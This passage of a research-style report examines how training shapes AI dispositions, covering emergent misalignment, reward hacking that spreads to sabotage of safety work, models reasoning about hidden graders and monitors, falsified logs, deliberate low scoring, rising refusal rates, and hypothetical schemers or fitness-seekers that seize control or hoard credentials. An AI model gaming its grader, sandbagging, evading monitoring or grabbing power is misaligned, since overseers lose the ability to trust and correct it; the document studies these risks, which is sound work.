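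Some of the differences between models may have causes other than differences in coupling. Ministral lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its shift could be due to that loss. For Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning method left a large part of the network unchanged, which might explain why nothing changed in the results. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their results can't show how much the spillover would vary between replicate runs.

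Incidental features of the training data, such as answer length, can also affect the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then tried to reverse it with good advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough, and further bad advice did not bring the misalignment back. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model had learned better values.

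Even so, spillover is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on a test prompt before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to that prompt would be afterwards. When training and test prompts produced more similar activity, fine-tuning also tended to shift that activity in more similar ways. This fits the account of interference given earlier, if prompts that a model processes similarly also tend to have similar gradients. A developer might therefore be able to estimate in advance which untrained situations a dataset will affect.

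### Training on beneficial traits

Good behavior can spread too. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment that used a training set of realistic conversations written to reward traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. The set covered 15 traits in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. One model received these conversations as 5 percent of its reinforcement learning data. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but received only standard data.

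The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 independently constructed evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on 3, by tests of statistical significance. The evaluations covered deception, cheating on coding tasks and mental health advice, among other subjects.

In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the special 5 percent to conversations about health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another model improved on health evaluations even though its special data included no health or science conversations.

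The most useful comparison for learning which behaviors selection affects kept the conversations the same and changed the reward. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations when graders rewarded the beneficial traits, but on none when they rewarded general helpfulness instead. The difference must therefore come from what the graders rewarded. This is good evidence that a training objective can shape behavior in situations that were not scored during training.

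Part of the improvement reflects more frequent refusals rather than better judgment. The model refused 23.9 percent of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and its refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. But on questions that neither model refused, it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. On evaluations drawn from real use, the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points. The published error bars cover variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the result would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

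The evaluations may also be closer to the training data than they appear. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests of deception, cheating and truthfulness could depend partly on a general tendency toward honesty. In their comparison of OpenAI models, a single common factor explained 28 percent of the variance between alignment evaluations, against 15 to 21 percent expected by chance. Such a tendency would make hitchhiking easier, but most of the variation was specific to particular evaluations or groups of them.

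### Where spillover stops

Training on conversations does not reliably carry over to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts over many steps. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task properly. They first taught the models facts about such hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning in environments where the hacks worked. As the models learned to hack, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

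The researchers then applied safety training based on human preferences, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misalignment on chat-like tests. On some agentic tests, however, up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained. The safety training had selected for good behavior in conversations, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the misalignment that remained in agentic tasks.

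*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment rose when models began to hack rewards, while runs that never learned to hack showed no such increase. If chance determines whether a run discovers a hack, it may also determine whether many other dispositions change.

How far misbehavior spreads also depends on how the training prompt presents it. In inoculation prompting, developers add a training instruction that makes the hack acceptable. This reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in the experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that hacked under such prompts had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that never learned to hack.

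But such measures may only hide some of the misalignment they seem to remove. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea, up to 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, depending on the question. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in the training data. Even with 90 percent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25 percent when the model was told to format its answer like code.

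Further training on good examples can nearly eliminate such hidden behavior. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when given the coding instruction, about ten times the rate without it.

Spillover can also depend on chance. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching details of Adolf Hitler's life, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Nine of the copies seldom or never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction. With the training instruction, they almost always claimed to be Hitler when asked their name. With an instruction to be funny when roleplaying, which was not part of the training, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time. The copies differed only in their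 random seeds, so chance determined how strongly training affected their behavior under an instruction it had not included.

### Coupling and the drift barrier

The illustrative model of gradient noise can be extended to give a rough idea of how much coupling matters. Suppose a fraction *f* of training examples exercise a rare behavior directly, and a fraction *g* exercise a common one. Suppose also that each change in the common behavior produces a change *c* times as large in the rare one. If both signals are equally strong on their own examples, the rare behavior responds as though its exposure were about

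f + c·g.

With *f* at one in a million, *g* at 5 percent and *c* at only 0.01, the total is about 0.0005, roughly 500 times the direct exposure. With the values used earlier, the settling time falls from 100 million steps to about 200,000. A weak link to a common behavior can lift a rare one well above the level at which noise or its starting tendency would decide the outcome, so low direct exposure alone doesn't show that a disposition is unselected.

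This calculation leaves out whether the change serves the objective. When training exercises a behavior directly, later examples correct it if it goes too far, but a behavior that changes only through coupling gets no such correction. Without that correction, reward for correct answers could produce a model that copied wrong hints, much as it produced the model that refused every question labeled B. Agential prediction therefore needs both evidence that training had an effect and a reason to think that what worked in training works in the new situation.

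Developers can test for coupling by changing the reward for a common behavior and measuring a rare one, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they replaced the reward for beneficial traits. To find out whether training shaped the coding model's response to failed backups, a developer could train several copies with a reward for thoroughness on ordinary bug fixes and several without it, then give all of them the billing task. A consistent difference between the groups would show that the disposition had hitchhiked on thoroughness. The test would have to use the billing task itself, with its tools and files, because the model could give a reassuring answer when asked what a good engineer should do with failed backups and still ignore them at work.

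## Observations of large production models

Large models are too expensive to train dozens of times with different rewards. Evidence about their dispositions therefore comes mostly from observing the finished models, and sometimes from checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. We can learn the most about selection from these observations when we know what the training contained. The clearest case concerns tokens that were absent from the training data.

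### Tokens that hardly occur in training

Before training a language model, developers fix its vocabulary of tokens with a separate program, which repeatedly merges character sequences that often occur together in a sample of text. If the sample differs from the training data, some tokens rarely appear in training. In the coding model StarCoder2, several such tokens came from a single document that illustrated how long a Java variable name can be. The most famous rarely trained token, SolidGoldMagikarp, belongs to the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) flagged it as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2 itself. Those two models reuse GPT-2's vocabulary but learned from other text.

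Researchers looked at models' weights to find tokens that rarely or never appeared in training. A model stores a list of numbers for each token, the input embedding, and looks it up whenever it reads that token. In most models nothing else uses these numbers, so during a batch without the token they receive neither a direct training signal nor interference from training on other tokens, and only weight decay can change them. The embedding of an unseen token should therefore shrink toward zero, or stay near its small starting value if the developers don't apply weight decay to it.

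In version 1.7 of the open model OLMo, weight decay acts on every embedding, and those of unseen tokens are close to zero. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, it acts only on weights that the current batch uses, so the embeddings of rare tokens are small but clearly above zero. All of these models learned to predict the next token, so the difference comes from how weight decay was applied, not from the objective.

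Training changes the numbers a model uses to write a token, called its output embedding, even if the token never occurs in the training data. At every training step, the model assigns some probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the update lowers the probability of the wrong ones. A token that never occurs is always wrong, so every update lowers its probability. All such tokens receive nearly the same updates, so their output embeddings come to point in a similar direction, which gives Land and Bartolo a second way to find them. Training thus selects strongly against writing these tokens but does not select for how the model responds to reading them.

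OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token appeared in training, and both measures tracked these counts over ten orders of magnitude. Land and Bartolo also prompted the model to repeat each of 49,575 tokens, and it gave 191 of them a probability below 1 percent on every prompt. Of these, 175 were among the 2 percent of tokens with the most suspicious weights. In most of the models they studied, 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary failed the repetition test.

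Researchers can predict from a model's weights which tokens it will mishandle, but not how it will mishandle them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o often replaced such a token with something else and then could not tell the two apart, or fell into repetition. One token apparently made GPT-4o end its answer. A model's failure to repeat such a token is only partly an unselected response, because training has taught the model never to write it. Later work found milder effects of the same kind for tokens that are rare in the training data but not absent. Pinto and colleagues traced poor predictions of rare tokens to weight decay, and Kar traced underestimated probabilities to the Adam optimizer.

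### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Most behaviors have no separate parameters that researchers can inspect. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a report on the model's abilities and safety) describes one behavior that surprised its researchers. They connected two copies of the model and gave them no particular task. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. By turn 30, most had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with profuse thanks, Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such experiments recalls that basically all the conversations took the same course, though they ended in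 somewhat different places.

Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reported that it had emerged "without intentional training for such behaviors." An attractor is a condition toward which a system tends from many starting points. The state also appeared outside conversations between copies of the model. In automated tests that gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful, it reached the state within 50 turns about 13 percent of the time.

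Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to a game in which an image generator keeps copying its own pictures and usually ends up with the same kind of caricature. On this explanation, each copy of Claude returns a slightly stronger version of what it has just read. If every message contained 10 percent more spiritual language than the one before, a barely noticeable trace would grow nearly 300-fold over 60 messages. Copies that could end the conversation did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage, which fits a gradual build-up.

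If this is right, a trait could be nearly neutral in training and still dominate a model's behavior in a situation that training never included. A trace of spiritual language would barely change the score of any one answer to a user, so training would do little to remove it.

Amplification doesn't explain why the trace was spiritual. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarize the writer Nostalgebraist's argument that developers define the assistant's character only loosely and the model fills the gaps with patterns from its pretraining and later training. Those patterns can show more clearly when no human is in the conversation.

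Their own experiment suggests that many models have a characteristic end state. They had two copies of the same model debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Conversations from different models began close together and then moved apart. For every model, the average squared distance from its endings to those of the nearest other model was at least 1.5 times the spread among its own endings. The endings stayed comparable when the researchers gave both copies neutral roles, and when they repeated some of the debates with three random seeds. Because the seeds changed only the conversation and not the trained model, the result shows a stable disposition in each finished model. Replicate training runs would be needed to test whether the same training would produce it again.

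Anthropic's later models behave differently. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models and classified how each conversation ended.

| Model | Type of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emoji | 57% |
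| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

The bliss ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness also became a less common main subject, falling from 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations to fewer than 5 percent of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's.

Models other than Claude also reach the bliss state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports an experiment in which copies of each of six models, only one of them from Anthropic, exchanged 60 messages. Several of the models reached the state, which suggests that its cause is not specific to Anthropic's training.

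It seems unlikely that training selected directly for the whole pattern, since that would require rewarding long exchanges of spirals and silence. The pattern is more plausibly a side effect of developers rewarding warmth, curiosity and agreement with users, because when two models with these habits talk to each other, neither changes the subject. Human writing about minds and meditation could have supplied the theme. The content would then reflect a tendency that existed before this training, and the training would explain part of its intensity, but no published experiment on Claude separates the two influences.

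### Thinking about the grader

Researchers could test checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, which provided direct evidence that training strengthened a disposition. In the experiment with broken promises, the late checkpoint depended far more than the early one on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested four checkpoints on purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They again compared copies trained on opposite documents, this time with the grader preferring one style and users the other. Other comparisons replaced the users or the grader with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law.

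Across 14 coding tests, o3 sided with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever authority the grader was set against. The differences between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply learn the documents better, but doesn't refute it, since a model indifferent between users and European law would show no difference however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations separately and found none that adequately accounted for the trend. The increase was clear on short programming problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other main tests.

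All four checkpoints come from one training run, so chance could have contributed to the trend. Results from two other models make that less likely. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained both on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one style choice in short programming problems, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Both models moved in the direction that a reward for passing tests would favor.

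In March 2026, OpenAI researchers published an account of how such a disposition arises. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored when the grading or monitoring isn't part of the task's own story. During part of o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training, metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although training had included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, which also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

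OpenAI's researchers suggest that thinking about the grader helps a model earn reward on many kinds of tasks, so extensive reinforcement learning may repeatedly select for it. This resembles the earlier prediction that varied training favors general strategies. The researchers have seen the same increase in more recent training runs, so it is probably not an accident of a single run.

Selection for reasoning about hidden checks did not determine how the model acted. In one test, the model filled in a private survey about how much power it wanted and then had to give a safety board a copy. It reasoned about hidden checks more often as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began.

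The vocabulary of the reasoning also looks arbitrary. The model increasingly used the words "watchers," "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was grading or monitoring it. The evaluator METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to organizations such as Redwood Research, and OpenAI's researchers add that "Redwood" seems to stand for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. It is hard to see how a grader that checks results would favor one of these words over another. Training probably selected the concept, while the word for it came from chance or earlier habits, much as natural selection favored white, thick shells in *Cerion* snails without determining how the shells grew.

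Later alignment training had mixed effects, according to OpenAI's comparison of the late checkpoint with the released o3.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring low | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

OpenAI's researchers could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that the model had acquired better reasons or had stopped writing its reasoning down. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

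### Estimating rates too low to observe

If a behavior occurs in 0.03 percent of a model's answers, a test of 1,000 answers would miss it about three times in four, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 300,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such behaviors from tests in which they never appear.

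Their method starts from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a behavior even if the behavior doesn't appear when a tester tries the prompt. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers or, if the behavior is a specific answer, calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities. Elicitation probabilities vary enormously between prompts, and much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest ones.

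Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions, when *n* is large,

−log Q(n) = C·n^(−k),

where C and *k* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate them from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger values of *n*.

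Suppose a tester tries 1,000 versions of the billing task on the coding model from the first section, and measures the chance that it ignores the failed backups in each. The chance is one in a million (1 in 10⁶) for the tenth-worst version and one in 10,000 (1 in 10⁴) for the worst. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 therefore reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of versions also reduces it by a third, the chance would be about 0.2 percent for the worst of 10,000 versions and about 1.7 percent for the worst of 100,000.

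Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time, but the average error over all combinations of models and sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that offered it chances to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. It answered them under 100,000 different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. The forecasts of the highest probability differed from the true value by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

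The calculation doesn't require a theory of the model's goals. It is the same whether the coding model ignores backups because digressions reduced its reward, because it inherited the habit from pretraining, or by chance. Such a theory may still help a tester choose which behavior to measure.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same branch of statistics to calculate how likely a service is to receive at least one prompt above a given level of risk. If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds that level, a service that receives 10,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one.

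Both calculations assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. That assumption is weakest for dispositions with an unusual trigger. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes behaved well until a question mentioned fishing or the sea, and a thousand prompts on other subjects might not reveal this. Tests might also miss behavior triggered by under-trained tokens. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, much less than the increase from a small test to billions of requests.

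### What secret training data and rewards conceal

Forecasting how often a behavior will occur doesn't show how it arose. For OLMo, researchers could compare each token's weights with how many times it appeared in training. Outsiders have no such figures for Claude's conversations about consciousness, and they don't know what its graders rewarded. Anthropic says that nobody trained the bliss state intentionally, but selection could still have contributed, because a grader can favor a style that nobody meant to reward.

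Comparing a model before and after its later training helps narrow down where a trait came from. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a psychological questionnaire about the world to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, both as pretrained and after Meta's later training. The pretrained model rated the world about as good, safe and alive as people do. The later version rated it significantly lower on all three, so its gloomier view did not come from pretraining alone. Meta is unlikely to have rewarded this view deliberately, so it may have hitchhiked on a trait that was rewarded, such as caution. To find out, Meta would have to repeat the later training with different rewards, using a few replicate runs to rule out chance.

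Anthropic could make the same kind of comparison by running open-ended conversations with checkpoints of Claude Opus 4. If the spiritual themes were already common soon after pretraining, they would be a tendency the model started with. If they appeared during reinforcement learning, researchers could look for the reward that produced them.

Later models are less useful for this purpose because publishing a finding can affect how they are trained. Transcripts of the bliss state have circulated online since at least 2025, so newer models may have been pretrained on them. Developers also turn misbehavior caught in deployment into new tests, and OpenAI's researchers warn that improving a model's scores on such tests could keep selecting for awareness of monitoring. Training may therefore select for or against a disposition that it didn't affect in the previous model, and an outsider comparing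 the two models would see that the behavior had changed but not why.

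## Which dispositions can be predicted by treating the model as an agent

Someone who has to rely on a model rarely knows how each of its dispositions arose. Asking what would have earned reward is the cheapest way to predict its behavior, because it takes only a description of the training objective. The argument against relying on this method everywhere is short:

1. Agential prediction is reliable for a disposition only if the objective shaped it.
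2. Training shapes only those differences between behaviors that it can distinguish from noise.
3. Agential prediction is therefore unreliable for dispositions that are effectively unselected.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises need some correction.

### Testing the premises

A prediction based on reward can come true for a disposition that reward never affected. If the coding model learned from human writing to report failed backups, a forecaster who expected it to do so because graders prefer such reports would still be right. In Okasha's terms, the disposition would be useful without being an adaptation. The forecast would fail without warning wherever human habits and the grader's preferences diverge.

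Even when the objective shaped a disposition, treating the model as an agent that pursues that objective may not predict it. Højmark and colleagues describe a well-known case in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right. Reward shaped this behavior, since running left would never have reached the coin, but anyone who expected the agent to go left for a coin on the left would have been wrong. Like the models that learned to follow users' hints, the agent had learned something that worked only in training.

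The claim that training shapes only what it can distinguish has some quantitative support. In the replicator-type equation from *Beam Model Technical Report*, the log odds of a behavior change at a rate of approximately

2·κη·g·π(1 − π),

where π is the behavior's share of attempts, g its advantage in reward in standard deviations, and κη a constant for the training recipe. A behavior with g near zero should stay at its starting frequency. The developers estimated the constant from one completed run. A related equation then predicted how much reward 318 runs would gain, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. A forecast based only on the best result among several attempts by the starting model reached 0.46. The developers also predicted correctly whether misbehaviors would become more or less common under different reward functions. Those misbehaviors had a measurable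 advantage or disadvantage, so the tests support the prediction about neutral behaviors only indirectly.

The self-reinforcing preferences in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* grow only while the model is still moving away from a worse option, so they don't contradict this prediction, though they seem to. If the model has only two options and they are equally rewarded, neither scores above average and both accounts predict no change.

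Training also changes behaviors that it doesn't select for or against, because training one behavior can interfere with others. Beam's developers trained the model on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began to ask unnecessary questions in other conversations. They had to add graders that penalized needless questions and unwarranted refusals to answer. So training can change almost any behavior, but it brings a behavior close to what the objective favors only if better versions score higher than worse ones.

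### How different motives can fit the same training

The agent that ran to the right shows why it may help to study what produces a behavior. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris did this in December 2025 with the behavioral selection model. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside an AI that influences what the AI does. In a cleaning robot, for example, one pattern might trigger a grabbing motion whenever trash is in view. A pattern has more influence the more the AI's actions would change without it, and training increases the influence of patterns that lead to rewarded actions. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models in these terms, arguing that a vocabulary closer to how training works could lead to better alignment research.

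Mallen and Shlegeris treat a motive as a pattern that favors actions it predicts will lead to a certain result. To work out whether training will strengthen a motive, they trace how the AI's actions affect its test results and ratings, how these determine its reward, and how reward determines which patterns still have influence after release. A motive gains influence if pursuing it tends to raise reward, whatever its aim. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where developers record its reward. If passing tests is the only way to raise that number, the motive leads to the same actions as wanting the reward itself, and training strengthens it. If the AI can edit the file, it may do that instead. Editing the file doesn't strengthen the motive, because the training update uses the original number.

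Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three families of motives that could all earn close to the maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want to keep their influence on the model's behavior, or want something that leads directly to that influence, such as reward. Schemers want something they could achieve with influence after release, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it. The third family is mixtures of narrow motives, such as passing tests in coding tasks and sounding agreeable in conversation. The motives developers intend usually earn a little less than these, because a model that follows its instructions will sometimes pass up reward.

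On an ordinary bug fix, a coding model from any of these families would read the failing test, make a small change and run the tests again. The families might behave differently if the model found a password that gave it control of the company's servers. A schemer might keep the password for later. A model that cared only about reward on the current task would use it if that raised its score. A model with a mixture of narrow habits might ignore it, because none of the habits applies. A forecaster could not tell from the training record which of these to expect.

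If several motives earn the same reward, the choice among them depends on the model's starting tendencies and on features of the training process unrelated to reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which the conclusion depends on prior beliefs as well as evidence. The formula given earlier for training with a penalty on departures from the starting model multiplies an action's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. We can apply it to motives to illustrate how much starting tendencies can matter. Suppose that a general desire for reward drives 1 percent of a model's attempts at the start and narrow habits drive the rest. If both earn the same reward, the general motive's share stays at 1 percent. With β at 0.01, an average reward advantage of 0.01 for the general motive raises its share to only 2.7 percent,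 but an advantage of 0.05 raises it to 60 percent.

There are theoretical arguments for expecting either a schemer or a fitness-seeker. Some researchers expect scheming because there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, and nearly all of those goals would make a model scheme. However, the number of possible goals is weak evidence unless we know how easily training reaches each one. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer needs an extra rule for seeking reward only as long as this serves its long-term goal. If seeking reward always serves that goal during training, the rule never affects behavior there, and it might decay and leave a fitness-seeker.

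This claim concerns the schemer's readiness to stop cooperating, a disposition that is effectively unselected. Disuse only ends the selection that maintained the trait, as with the eyes of cavefish. The machinery behind it would persist unless something else removed it, such as weight decay or interference from common tasks. Nobody knows how strongly these would act on it.

### Whether general motives govern rare situations

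The most serious objection to the argument is that training doesn't have to shape each disposition separately. We can often predict how a colleague who badly wants a promotion will behave in a kind of meeting she has never attended. If training on common tasks gives a model a general motive, we could predict its behavior in untrained situations in the same way. For example, a model that cared about its users' interests would report failed backups even though it had never encountered one in training.

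There is also reason to expect general motives, because varied training can reinforce them on every task. A model has no habit yet for a new kind of task, but it may still be able to work out what would score well. Similarly, in pretraining, many texts reinforce a rule of grammar, but only one reinforces the memory of its exact wording.

A disposition with low exposure can still be predicted by treating the model as an agent, as the objection says, but the objection depends on training being varied enough that narrow motives keep missing some of the reward. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, such as a set of tests and one rating network, and a model with one habit for each could then earn nearly all the reward. In the illustration above, the general motive's average advantage of 0.05 could come from earning 0.5 more on the tenth of tasks for which the model has no suitable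 habit. Once the model has habits for all but 2 percent of tasks, the average advantage is 0.01, and the general motive's expected share falls from 60 percent to under 3 percent.

Observations of real models are mixed. OpenAI's o3 came to side with its grader over several other authorities as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo may differ from o3 in many relevant ways, including ability and the amount of reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, with detailed documentation, so researchers could investigate the difference. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' score-chasing as increasingly like fitness-seeking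 but still somewhat incoherent.

Even when a general motive does form, reward may not determine which one it is. A model could want a high reward for the whole task, which reinforcement learning calls an episode. Alternatively, each action could aim at its own return, the sum of the rewards that follow it:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and γ a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end. If γ is 1, every action in the episode then has the same return, equal to the reward for the episode, and training can't tell the two motives apart. They could still differ in a new situation. A plan to seize control of the reward system takes many actions, and a model in which each action cares only about its own return has less reason to carry out its part.

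A model could also aim to remain in use, even if that meant less reward. Redwood Research calls this influence-seeking and points out that training might favor it slightly over reward-seeking. Common algorithms stop an update from changing an action's probability by more than about 20 percent. Beyond that limit, a higher reward adds no influence, so a model that gambled on a few enormous rewards would do worse than one that sought influence directly. Even someone who knows the algorithm may therefore struggle to identify the quantity that shaped the model.

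Uncertainty about a model's motives matters only where the possible motives would lead to different actions. A forecaster can list the motives that fit the training and work out what the model would do under each. Under all of them it would rerun the tests after a bug fix, so that prediction is safe even though the motive is unknown. What it would do with the password depends on which motive it has, and the training objective doesn't determine that.

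### Motives that training never evaluates

Reward can affect a motive only if that motive produces some of the model's attempts. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes this point by noting that during reinforcement learning a model tries out both different actions and different reasons for them. In the paper's example of a negotiation game, honest cooperation, flattery and quiet coercion can all close a deal on similar terms. All three earn about the same reward, so training reinforces whichever approach the model happened to use. Reasons are even less constrained than actions, because many reasons can lead to the same action.

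The sampling problem for rare behaviors therefore applies to motives too. If the starting model almost never reasons from concern for the user while it negotiates, reinforcement learning has little concern to strengthen, even if attempts made from concern would score just as well. Events early in a training run can also make a behavior rare. A model penalized early on for a crude form of cheating may never try a subtler form that would have scored higher. Someone who knew only the reward function would then wrongly expect the model to use the subtler form.

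Some evidence suggests that the reasons behind an action affect what training reinforces. Training on correct answers can still increase reward hacking if the model was looking for exploits when it reasoned its way to them. Prompts that present a hack as acceptable also reduce the spread of other misbehavior, as described earlier. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* concedes that none of these results separates the effect of motives from the effects of actions or related mechanisms. It also says a model could learn to give itself benign explanations that have little to do with what drives its behavior.

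A model that understood its training might even control which motives the training reinforced. It could attach its preferred reasons to its highest-scoring attempts, so that training reinforced both. Its starting motives would then affect which motives training could select, so a forecaster would need to know the starting model even to predict heavily rewarded behaviors.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, raised a different objection, that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection. He expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs, and Mallen later agreed that it might be the most important. People who think about their goals sometimes revise them, and an AI that reasons at length about its goals could do the same after training has ended.

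Motives that concern reward may be especially unstable. A model in use may receive no reward, so wanting reward gives it little guidance, and if it works out what to want instead, it could settle on almost anything. Redwood Research worries that one copy of a model might adopt an ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared memory or by influencing later training. The goal would need to arise only once. If it had a one in a million chance of arising in each conversation, there would be a 95 percent chance of it arising at least once in three million conversations. Something similar happened on a small scale when xAI's chatbot Grok went through a period of often calling itself MechaHitler on X.

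Selection would still operate in such a case, but it would favor ideas that spread well between copies of the model, regardless of how much reward they had received in training. Treating the model as an agent would then be a less reliable way to predict its dispositions, even those that the training objective had shaped thoroughly. Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative, and the concern is greatest for future systems that keep long-term memories and communicate with one another.

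### A test with four questions

The results from both fields suggest four questions to ask before predicting any disposition from the objective. This four-question test is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has validated it.

1. How many informative examples did training contain?
2. Did the objective distinguish between the possible variants of the behavior?
3. Is the behavior coupled to others that training selected?
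4. Do replicate runs agree on it?

An example is informative if it lets training compare variants. Beam's developers had to meet this requirement when they taught the model to admit that it did not know an answer. A correct answer scored 1, an admission 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, so guessing had a higher expected reward only if the model had a better than even chance of being right. But the starting model rarely admitted ignorance, so its groups of attempts usually contained no admission to compare with a wrong answer. The developers therefore first trained it on examples, two thirds of which were admissions. They then had the model attempt each candidate question 16 times and discarded the questions on which every attempt received the same reward.

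Training refined the behavior well when informative examples were available. Of the test questions the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41 percent incorrectly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12 percent afterward. A forecaster who only counted the factual questions in the training data would not have understood why the original model learned so little from them.

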